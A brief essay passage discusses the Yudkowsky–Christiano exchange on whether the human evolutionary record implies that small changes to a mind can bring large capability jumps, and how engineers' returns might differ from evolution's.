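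Yudkowsky replied to Christiano that, whatever evolution selected for, a modest number of genetic changes turned an ape into a species that can build nuclear plants, so such a step must be possible. This is a good reason to think small changes to a mind can have large effects. But it does not show how much selection those changes took, or whether the later ones were harder to find than the earlier ones.

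The returns to natural selection are also only a rough guide to the returns engineers would get. Yudkowsky points out that evolution has very rarely produced a freely rotating wheel, because the intermediate forms are hard to reach, while an engineer can imagine the whole design. He expects improvements to be easier for engineers than for evolution. Engineers might not face the same decline if returns fell for hominins because useful mutations had to spread one after another, but they probably would if returns fell because better minds are inherently harder to design.
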